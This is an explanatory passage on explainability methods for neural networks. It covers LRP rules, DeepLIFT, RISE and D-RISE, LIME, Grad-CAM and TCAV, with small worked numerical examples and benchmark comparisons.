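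Many practitioners use different rules at different depths. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a common combination, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. The basic rule keeps evidence against a class, which makes sense near the output, where the layers have to tell classes apart. Lower down, it tends to give speckled maps, and a rule that favours positive contributions gives smoother ones. Some users add a "flat" rule in the lowest layer, which divides each unit's relevance equally among its input pixels. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a similar scheme for tissue images, with the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the classification layer and alpha-beta in the convolutional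 layers.

### DeepLIFT shares out differences

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, explains how far the output is from its value at a baseline. It first runs the baseline through the network and records every unit's activation, then does the same for the actual input. Each unit now has two totals, z′ for the baseline and z for the input. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives each nonlinearity g a multiplier, the change in its output divided by the change in its total:

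(g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

The multiplier for a connection is its weight. Multipliers combine across layers as gradients do. An input's attribution is its combined multiplier times its difference from the baseline, x_i − x′_i. Biases get no credit because they are the same for the input and the baseline.

For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0), the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1 for x1 and x2, so each gets ½, and x3 gets 0. DeepLIFT therefore gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients, (½, ½, 0), without evaluating any points between the baseline and the input.

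Working with differences also avoids sudden jumps in the attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the gradient times the input are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 assigns 0.01 to x.

The Rescale rule can still give no credit to an input that matters. A network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the ReLU outputs 0 at both points, so x1 gets all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative, RevealCancel, separates the positive change in the ReLU's input, +1 from x1, from the negative change, −3 from x2. It measures the effect of each change both before and after the other and averages the two results. The +1 raises the ReLU's output by 1 if applied first and by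 0 if applied after the −3, so its average effect is ½. The average effect of the −3 is −½. Because the network subtracts the ReLU's output from x1, x1 gets 1 − ½ = ½ and x2 gets ½, which matches Shapley–Shubik.

RevealCancel can give credit to noise that never activated a unit, so it isn't always the better choice. Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on a network that detected two short patterns in simulated DNA. When the task was to detect both patterns together, Rescale sometimes missed one. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers fixed this and produced less noise than using RevealCancel throughout. So DeepLIFT users also have a reason to mix rules by depth.

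### Backpropagation with a different slope

Ancona and colleagues prove that epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both ordinary backpropagation, except that another number replaces the slope g′(z) at every nonlinearity.

| Method | Number used at each nonlinearity | Multiplied at the end by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | g′(z) | x |
| Epsilon-LRP | g(z)/z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (g(z) − g(z′))/(z − z′) | x − x′ |

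The proof for LRP is short if ε is small enough to ignore. Suppose each unit j in some layer has relevance R_j = x_j·m_j, its activation times some factor. This is true at the output, where the factor is 1 for the logit. The activation x_j is g(z_j), so the basic rule gives the layer below

R_i = Σ_j (w_ji·x_i / z_j) · g(z_j)·m_j = x_i · Σ_j w_ji · (g(z_j)/z_j) · m_j

Unit i's relevance is again its activation times a factor, which backpropagation would compute if g(z_j)/z_j replaced the slope g'(z_j). The same step works in every layer down to the input.

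For a ReLU, g(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, which is the ReLU's slope. So in a ReLU network, epsilon-LRP with a negligible ε is the gradient times the input, which explains the zeros at (1, 1, 1), where the gradient is zero. With a negligible ε, the epsilon rule is therefore also subject to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in deep networks to vary erratically between nearby inputs. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that LRP avoids this problem because it "does not rely on gradients". That is a better argument for the gamma and alpha-beta rules, which give different results from gradients.

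DeepLIFT's ratio is the average slope of one nonlinearity between its two totals. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network, and DeepLIFT approximates this by averaging the slope of each nonlinearity separately. In a ReLU network without biases, and with a baseline of zero, all these methods agree. Doubling the input then doubles the output, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input and averaging doesn't change it. Biases make the methods differ, as in the three-input network.

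Because of this equivalence, Ancona and colleagues can implement epsilon-LRP by overriding the gradient of each nonlinearity with a function of a few lines and leaving the remaining computation to the software's own backpropagation.

### Where the rules break

The ratio g(z)/z works only if g(0) = 0, as it is for ReLU and tanh. A sigmoid unit outputs ½ at z = 0, so its ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, though the true slope is about ¼ at both points. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has the same problem because it outputs about 0.69 at z = 0. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed on networks with these units and concentrated its attributions on a few features. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because its ratio is an average slope, which for a sigmoid can never exceed the maximum slope of ¼.

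When a network multiplies activations together, DeepLIFT's attributions may not sum to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2). At (2, 1), both ReLUs output 1, so the product is 1. At the baseline (0, 0), the product is 0. The multiplier is ½ for the ReLU after x1 and 1 for the one after x2. The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which is 1 in both cases. So x1 gets 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 and x2 gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. These attributions sum to 2, twice the actual change in output. Integrated Gradients gives ¾ and ¼, which sum to the correct total of 1.

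Products are common in LSTMs, a type of network for sequences in which "gates" multiply signals to control what passes through. Ancona and colleagues advise against this version of DeepLIFT for such networks. LRP also needs a special rule for products, and *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) extends LRP to handle them.

### One function, two networks

Sundararajan and colleagues object that rules like these violate implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. Their example compares

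- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Networks A and B always give the same output, because the totals inside their outer ReLUs differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both output 0. At (3, 1) both output 1. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, but DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B. In A, the −1 is applied inside the outer ReLU, which shrinks the credit of both inputs. In B, it is inside the ReLU that handles x1, so it shrinks only the credit of x1. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could produce either version by chance.

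They report that LRP also gives different answers for the two networks, but this depends on the rule. The epsilon rule with a negligible ε equals the gradient times the input here. Gradients depend only on the function, so the rule gives (3, −1) for both networks, and the biases absorb the remaining −1. If LRP instead divides the bias's share among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, it gives the same two answers as DeepLIFT. The alpha-beta rule can violate the axiom even without biases. With α = 1 and β = 0, the attributions at (3, 1) are (2, 0) if the network computes x1 − x2 directly, but (1.5, 0.5) if it uses two layers to compute (x1 + x2) − 2·x2.

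An explanation that changes with the network's structure is a problem for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs, but it may be acceptable to someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its output, since A and B calculate the result differently. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* takes the latter view and presents the use of the network's structure as a strength of LRP, provided that the rules have a theoretical basis.

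Deep Taylor Decomposition, which LRP's inventors introduced in 2015, is meant to provide a basis for LRP's rules. It treats each unit's relevance as a function of the unit's inputs and looks for a root point, a nearby set of input values at which the relevance is zero. Each input's share is the slope of that function with respect to the input, times the input's distance from its value at the root point. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) shows that this yields the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in ReLU networks. This result depends on the assumption that a unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, which holds only approximately in lower layers.

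The root point is a choice, however, and it decides the answer. For the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 1), which outputs 2:

| Root point | How it is chosen | Shares of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | The nearest root | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Reduce only inputs with positive weights | (2, 0) |
| (0, 0) | Set all inputs to zero | (3, −1) |

All three pairs add up to 2. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) lists the search directions behind several LRP rules, including the first two in this table and the gamma rule. The theory explains what a rule assumes, but a user still needs some other reason to prefer one root point over the rest. The theory also doesn't restore implementation invariance, as the example with α = 1 and β = 0 shows.

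### Guided Backpropagation and the pattern methods

Guided Backpropagation also changes the backward pass. It computes gradients but sets the signal to zero at a ReLU if the ReLU's total was negative or the signal arriving from above is negative. This removes most evidence against a class. In network A, raising x2 from 0 to x1 − 1 steadily lowers the output, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that Guided Backpropagation always gives x2 a score of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues found that it was poor at picking out the pixels that distinguish one handwritten digit from another. It also doesn't fix saturation, so the inputs of the three-input network still get zeros at (1, 1, 1).

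PatternNet and PatternAttribution are based on the observation that a network's weights both detect signal and cancel noise. Suppose x1 contains a signal plus some noise, and x2 contains only the same noise. A unit can recover the signal by computing x1 − x2. Its weight on x2 is −1, so a gradient map would mark x2 as strongly as x1, even though x2 contains no signal. The two methods estimate from data which direction in each unit's inputs carries the signal. PatternNet passes back this direction in place of the weights, and PatternAttribution passes back the weights multiplied by it. Both would give x2 zero credit in this example. Estimating the directions requires training data as well as the network, though Alber and colleagues report that it takes less than an hour for ImageNet on one graphics processor.

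### Backward attribution as a game

The result by Ancona and colleagues does not cover the alpha-beta rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) covers both gradients and alpha-beta by describing the backward pass as a game between two players, which starts at the network's output. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to a unit in the layer below. The turn passes to the opponent when the weight is negative. An input's attribution depends on the weight of the routes that reach it, with routes counted as positive if they end on one player's turn and negative if they end on the other's. One version of the game, in which both players use their best strategies, gives exactly the gradient. Another version gives the alpha-beta rule for ReLU networks.

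Changing the game produces new rules. A "temperature" setting, for example, controls whether credit follows only the strongest connections or spreads over many. On ViT-B/16, an image classifier built as a transformer, the best new variant scored 0.711 for how well its attributions fell on the object, against 0.644 for the best existing methods and 0.509 for alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1. But existing LRP rules did better on tests of faithfulness that remove the highest-ranked pixels and measure the drop in the network's score. According to the paper, its games are one way of representing these rules, and a network's architecture doesn't dictate which game to use.

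### What the rules need from the network

LRP works without gradients, and Bach and colleagues note that it even works with units that have discontinuous activation functions. It requires each unit to be a function of a sum in which each term depends on a single input. Fully connected and convolutional layers have this form, and Bach and colleagues treat max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, as a limiting case of it. Products don't have this form, nor do transformer attention layers, which need their own rules. Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how best to handle max operations in DeepLIFT.

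Users often have to rewrite the network first. After training, batch normalisation, a common layer that stabilises training, multiplies each unit's total by one constant and adds another. Both constants can be folded into the weights and bias of the layer before it. This leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the attributions. Suppose a unit's inputs contribute 6 and −2, and the normalisation layer then adds 4, so the result and its relevance are both 8. With α = 1 and β = 0, half of the relevance goes to the 4 added by the separate normalisation layer, and the first input gets the other 4. After folding, the relevance is split between the first input's 6 and a bias of 4, so the first input gets 6/10 of 8, or 4.8.

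## How does RISE explain a model that can only be queried?

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its scores has no access to its gradients or layers, but can still change the input and see how the score changes. The simplest way to do this is occlusion, which hides one part of an image at a time, usually behind a grey or black square, and records how far the score falls.

At (1, 1, 1), occlusion gives zero to all three inputs of the three-input network, even x1 and x2, because each of them can substitute for the other. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, illustrate the same problem with a picture of a face. Covering only an eye or only the mouth may hardly lower the score, while covering both may lower it a lot.

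Hiding several parts at once would reveal this, but there are too many combinations to try them all. An image divided into 49 squares has 2⁴⁹ combinations, or about 560 trillion. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) tries a few thousand of them, chosen at random.

### The average score when a pixel is visible

A mask M has a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to hide. Multiplying the image x by the mask, pixel by pixel, gives the masked image x ⊙ M, and f(x ⊙ M) is the model's score for it, normally the probability of one class. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel i as the average score over random masks that keep it:

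S_i = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1]

This average can be written as a sum over all possible masks m. The factor m_i removes the masks that hide pixel i, and dividing by the chance of keeping the pixel makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1:

S_i = (1 / P[M_i = 1]) · Σ_m f(x ⊙ m) · m_i · P[M = m]

The sum has far too many terms to compute, so RISE draws N random masks and uses the estimate

S_i ≈ (1 / (N·p)) · Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) · M_k,i

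where p is the chance that a mask keeps a given pixel. The same N queries serve every pixel. Apart from the constant in front, the attribution map is just the sum of the masks, each weighted by the score that its masked image received.

Suppose the masks for the three-input network keep each input half the time and set it to 0 otherwise. The output is then 1 unless a mask hides both x1 and x2. Every mask that keeps x1 gives an output of 1, so x1 scores 1, and so does x2. x3 has no effect on the output, but it still scores 0.75 because only a quarter of the masks that keep it hide both x1 and x2.

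Only the differences between RISE scores are informative, because x3's score of 0.75 is just the average output over all masks. The rule from Taimeskhanov and Garreau that gave x3 a score of 5/6 has the same property. To correct for this, one can subtract from each feature's score the average output over the masks that hide it. That average is 0.5 for x1 and x2 and 0.75 for x3, which leaves scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0).

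The subtraction needs no extra queries. Let f̄ be the average score over all masks. It is p times the average when pixel i is visible plus 1 − p times the average when it is hidden, and rearranging gives

S_i − (average when hidden) = (S_i − f̄) / (1 − p)

Since f̄ and p are the same for every pixel, the subtraction does not change the order of the pixels. A heatmap coloured from its lowest value to its highest looks the same with or without the correction, which matters only to someone reading the numerical values.

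The corrected scores match Integrated Gradients here but don't satisfy completeness in general. If any one of three inputs were enough for an output of 1, each would score ¼, and the total would be ¾, not 1.

### Making the masks

Petsiuk and colleagues avoid hiding pixels independently because changing scattered single pixels can swing the score much as an adversarial example does. Independent masking would also give a poor estimate from a few thousand samples, because a 224 × 224 image has 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks.

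To make a mask, RISE sets each cell of a 7 × 7 grid to 1 or 0 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 × 256 pixels, so that each cell covers about 32 × 32, and cuts out a 224 × 224 area at a random position. The random shift keeps the cell borders from always falling in the same places. Smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges, which the network might mistake for objects, but it also produces mask values between 0 and 1, which dim some pixels rather than hiding them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the description of RISE as "the average score when a pixel is visible" is exact only if one ignores the smooth enlargement.

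In one example from the RISE paper, the image network ResNet50 predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. The same procedure works for any model that returns a number. For an image-captioning model, they used the probability of the next word as that number and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

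### LIME and Grad-CAM

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with sliding-window occlusion and two other methods. LIME, also a black-box method, cuts the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the scores, using samples close to the original image. The model's coefficients are the attributions. If LIME gave all eight on/off combinations of the three-input network equal weight, it would fit 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. These coefficients match the corrected RISE scores, but the fitted model predicts 1.25 at (1, 1, 1), where the network outputs 1. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a linear model may not describe a complex network faithfully. Hatakeyama et al. (2020) note in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* that the result also depends on how the image is cut up.

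Grad-CAM is a white-box method that uses a late layer of the network, usually the last convolutional one. This layer consists of many feature maps, each a coarse grid of activations that responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the gradient of the class score, averaged over the map's positions, and adds up the weighted maps. It then sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid, often only 7 × 7, to the size of the image. This takes one forward and one backward pass. An older method, CAM, needs no gradients but works only on networks that average each feature map just before the classification layer.

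### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Researchers had often judged attribution maps by whether they highlighted the object that a person would point to. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that this can penalise a correct explanation, for instance when a network recognises cars partly by the road. They introduced two tests that need no human markings:

- Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better.
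- Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an image that starts out without them. The score is again the area under the curve, and higher is better.

For the three-input network, a map that ranks x1 and x2 above x3 gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0 as the inputs are removed, so its deletion area is 0.5. A map that wrongly ranks x3 first gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, for an area of 0.83. Both tests use only the order of the features, so they can't detect that the score of 0.75 for x3 is misleading.

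The test results also depend on how pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often recognise a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, because an oval patch on a plain background might look like a balloon. Later researchers have criticised both tests for relying on artificial images.

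The pointing game, an older test, uses boxes that people have drawn around objects. An explanation counts as a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the box, and the score is the share of hits.

These were the 2018 results for deletion and insertion on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
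| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE scored best in all four comparisons, including against Grad-CAM, which has access to the network's internals. But RISE used 8,000 queries per image on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16, while LIME, also a black-box method, used 1,000. On VGG16 deletion, RISE led LIME by only 0.0034, and its own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs.

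RISE had mixed results in the pointing game. On VGG16, it scored 87.3% on the PASCAL VOC photographs, against 80.0% for the best white-box method in the comparison, and it was narrowly ahead on the harder MS COCO photographs. On ResNet50, it scored lower than CAM on both datasets, with 88.9% against 90.6% on VOC and 55.6% against 58.4% on COCO.

### How RISE has ranked since

Later tests produced conflicting rankings of RISE and Integrated Gradients. Fel and colleagues ran the deletion test, in which lower scores are better, on four image networks. Integrated Gradients beat RISE on all of them, though the scores on a version of ResNet50 were close, at 0.123 and 0.127. A year later, *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022), which shares authors with the first paper, found the opposite order on ResNet50 and VGG16, with RISE at 0.114 and 0.106 against 0.138 and 0.114 for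 Integrated Gradients. A difference of one or two hundredths in a deletion score is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

Occlusion varied even more. In Fel and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.350 on the ResNet50 variant, worse than deleting pixels in random order (0.235). In 2018 it had been fairly close to Grad-CAM. Differences in the hidden patches or fill colour might explain this.

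RISE has done best on insertion, with the highest score of any method on all four networks in the tests by Novello and colleagues. They suggest this is partly because RISE maps are spread out, which adds useful secondary detail early in the insertion test. Maps that sharply pick out a few decisive regions score better on deletion.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks. On ResNet-50, RISE tied with the plain gradient for last place in the pointing game, at 0.82 against 0.98 for Grad-CAM. A randomly chosen pixel would score about 0.6, because the boxes are large. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a more efficient form of attention, Grad-CAM fell to 0.55 and RISE scored 0.78. RISE makes no assumptions about the layers, so its performance is less likely to drop when the architecture changes. *Architecture-Aware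 Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) therefore uses it as a control, arguing that if a method built for a particular architecture can't beat RISE, that method's access to the network's internals has brought no benefit.

RISE also had the best average rank for stability when Nishankar and colleagues changed the images slightly. But they fixed the random seed, so this result may leave out the variation from drawing new masks.

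### Queries, noise and unfamiliar images

RISE is slow because it needs thousands of queries per image. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) reports that RISE took 46 minutes to process 210 images on a ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM took 10 seconds. The queries don't depend on one another, so a user with enough hardware can run many at once, but this doesn't reduce the cost for someone who pays per query.

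RISE maps are still noisy even with thousands of masks. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, found that maps from independent sets of masks had an average correlation of about 0.06 with 32 masks per set and 0.68 with 1,024. Fel and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.73 between a map made with 7,000 queries and a reference map made with 10,000. Petsiuk and colleagues show examples in which background noise remains, particularly when an image contains objects of different sizes.

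Some of this noise comes from the same offset that gave x3 its 0.75. With on/off masks and 8,000 queries, each pixel is visible 4,000 times, give or take 45. The formula divides by the expected count, so a pixel that happens to be visible more often gets a higher score even if it doesn't affect the model's output. The error is about 1% of the average score, which can hide a small real effect. Subtracting the average score from each query's score before weighting the masks removes this part of the noise.

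A photograph with half its area blacked out is also unlike anything in the training data, and using more masks doesn't fix this problem. A low score may mean that the mask hid something important, or only that the picture looks strange. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, measured how much this can matter. When they deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage in each image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 42%. After further training on images with missing patches, it fell only to 54%, while accuracy on complete images hardly changed. Part of the original drop was therefore probably due to unfamiliarity, though the network may also have learned to use other evidence. A user with only black-box access can't retrain the model to find out.

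For medical images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) adds that random masks may not correspond to realistic regions of tissue. The amount each mask hides also affects the results. Fel and colleagues used their own random-mask method to explain a language model's judgements of film reviews. They found that deleting one word at a time worked better, with a word-deletion score of 0.531 against 0.662 for their method (lower is better). Their masks removed about half the words, often including the critical ones. With masks that removed far fewer words, the method's score improved to 0.527.

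### D-RISE for object detectors

An object detector returns many candidate boxes, each with its own class probabilities, so RISE has no single score with which to weight a mask. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this with D-RISE. For each masked image, D-RISE compares every candidate box with the detection to be explained and multiplies up to three numbers:

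- the overlap of the two boxes, as a share of the total area they cover
- the cosine similarity of their class probabilities
- the detector's confidence that the candidate contains any object, if it reports one

Each mask's weight is the highest product among the candidates. A candidate's product is low if either its location or its class is wrong. The same 5,000 masks work for every detection in an image. The process took about 70 seconds for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN.

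The user can choose any box and label to explain, including those of an object the detector missed. In one photograph, the detector failed to report a backpack, but the map for "backpack" still highlighted its straps, which suggests that the network had picked up the relevant features and lost the object at a later step.

D-RISE scored 0.97 in the pointing game, against 0.73 for plain gradients and 0.52 for Grad-CAM. Those two were weak baselines because they explained only a class probability and couldn't separate one person in a picture from another. A test with a known cause is more convincing. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues trained a detector on pictures with a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot away from the hydrant, the detector detected a hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot.

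### Getting by with fewer queries

Fel and colleagues reduce the number of queries by choosing masks that cover the possible combinations more evenly than random ones. They also use a different measure, the Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the score that comes from a given region. If masks keep or hide each input of the three-input network with equal probability, x1 and x2 each account for a third of the variation on their own, and their interaction accounts for the rest, which means the two inputs don't act separately. The map uses total indices, which also include every interaction a region takes part in. For the three inputs, these are ⅔, ⅔ and 0.

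With 3,936 queries, about half of RISE's 8,000, this method beat RISE on deletion on all four networks. With 492 queries, it did worse than RISE on the ResNet50 variant, scoring 0.151 against 0.127 (lower is better). An index of variation has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish regions that raise the network's output score from regions that lower it. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from occlusion.

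Novello and colleagues measure the statistical dependence between each region's mask values and the score, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Their method needs 764 or 1,536 queries, and the 764-query version took about 1 second per image, compared with 8.4 seconds for RISE. Both versions did better than RISE on deletion and worse on insertion. For object detection, HSIC took 34 seconds per image and D-RISE took 155, and HSIC did better on insertion but worse on deletion.

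TRACE, introduced in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), searches for the best regions of an image instead of averaging over random masks. It divides the image into 64 regions and samples sets of a fixed number of them. It then keeps the sets with the highest scores and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round. The result can serve as a compact explanation or as the start of a full ranking, which takes roughly 1,500 to 4,100 queries per image.

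Gu and colleagues report that search methods score much higher on insertion than other methods, including RISE. Some of this advantage arises because the search chooses regions by the model's score when only those regions are visible, which is nearly what insertion measures. On images that ResNet-101 classified correctly, starting a step-by-step search from TRACE's regions improved insertion from 0.841 to 0.848 and worsened deletion from 0.130 to 0.142.

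## How does TCAV test whether a network uses a human concept?

TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, tests whether a network responds to a concept such as "striped" across a whole class of pictures. An attribution map of a zebra picture may show that the animal's flank raised the "zebra" score, but not whether the network responded to the stripes, the colour or the outline.

### From example pictures to a score

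The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept and a set of random pictures for contrast.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. In a convolutional layer, these include every feature map at every position.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is flat, like a straight line between two groups of points on paper.
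4. Take the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV.
5. For each picture in the class, compute how fast the class's logit changes as the activations move in the CAV's direction.
6. Report the share of pictures for which the logit rises. This share is the TCAV score.

In symbols, step 5 computes the sensitivity

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

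where a stands for the layer's activations for picture x, h for the rest of the network up to the class's logit, and v for the CAV. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The gradient doesn't depend on the concept, so one backward pass per picture is enough for any number of concepts at that layer.

Suppose a layer has only two units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains four zebra pictures:

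| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | −2.4 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

### What counting signs hides

The average sensitivity in this example is −0.2. A small step toward "striped" raises the logit for most of the pictures but lowers it on average, because the fourth picture has a large negative sensitivity. Kim and colleagues mention that one could replace the count with the sizes of the sensitivities, but they prefer the count because it is easy to interpret.

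The TCAV score doesn't measure a concept's importance, so a score of 0.75 for stripes doesn't mean that stripes account for three quarters of the logit. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

TCAV also counts a sensitivity of exactly zero the same as a negative one, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) note in *α-TCAV*. In the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), all the gradients are zero, so every concept would score 0, as if it always lowered the output. TCAV relies on gradients at the actual input, so saturation affects it just as it affects plain gradient maps.

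### Ruling out meaningless concepts

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 100,352 activations (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*). With that many dimensions and a few dozen pictures, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, whatever they contain.

Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each with a different batch of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and halve the usual significance threshold to correct for multiple tests. In one layer of GoogleNet, for example, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

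A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.009, so an average score of 0.53 passes easily. All the runs use the same concept examples, so the test can't detect a badly chosen set.

A relative CAV is trained against examples of related concepts instead of random pictures. This helps because CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To separate "striped" from similar textures, the user trains the classifier on striped pictures against a mix of dotted and meshed ones. The score shows whether the class's logit rises as the activations move toward "striped" and away from "dotted" and "meshed".

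### Image networks, captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogleNet and Inception V3, two widely used image networks. Many results were unsurprising, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others revealed biases, such as the high relevance of "female" to the class "apron", though neither network had been trained to recognise gender. With only 30 pictures per concept, TCAV showed that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested for the class "dumbbell". This fits an earlier finding that GoogleNet had learned to represent a dumbbell with an arm holding it.

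The TCAV paper includes a test with a roughly known answer, using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each one. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In others, random words replaced some of the captions. At one noise level, for example, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced. Four networks were trained, one per noise level, and each could learn to use the object, the caption or both.

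To find out whether the networks had learned to recognise the objects or depended on the captions, the researchers tested them on pictures without captions. Only a network that recognised the objects should still do well. They then made one CAV for each class's images and another for its captions. For the caption CAVs, they used pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

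For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions, and the image concept had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the image concept's score rose with the noise level. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV "closely matches" the truth, though they show the agreement only in charts and don't measure it numerically. They also showed people attribution maps of the same networks, but the maps were a poor guide to which concept mattered more.

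De Santis and colleagues ran a similar experiment with less favourable results. They used the same three classes but tagged the pictures with a coloured square containing a letter, such as "T" for taxis. They trained five networks, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures, and tested each on 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class. Networks trained with more tags misclassified these pictures more often. TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without tags, but for the others it gave high scores to both objects and tags, even where accuracy showed that one mattered much more. So two high TCAV scores don't show which concept matters more. De Santis and colleagues explain that the score ignores the size of the effect. They were promoting a rival method, but this explanation follows directly from the formula.

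Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. Doctors grade it by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the relevant signs had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score.

For grade 1, the results partly disagreed with medical practice. HMA, a type of aneurysm, had a fairly high score, although it indicates a more severe grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and HMA was more common in grade 2 pictures. The specialist reviewing the results said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1. Too much weight on HMA is a plausible explanation for the error, but it rests on one specialist's view, and nobody retrained the network to see whether reducing that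 weight would help.

### Scores that change from run to run

A CAV varies with the random examples used to compute it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that this variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The result held for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text.

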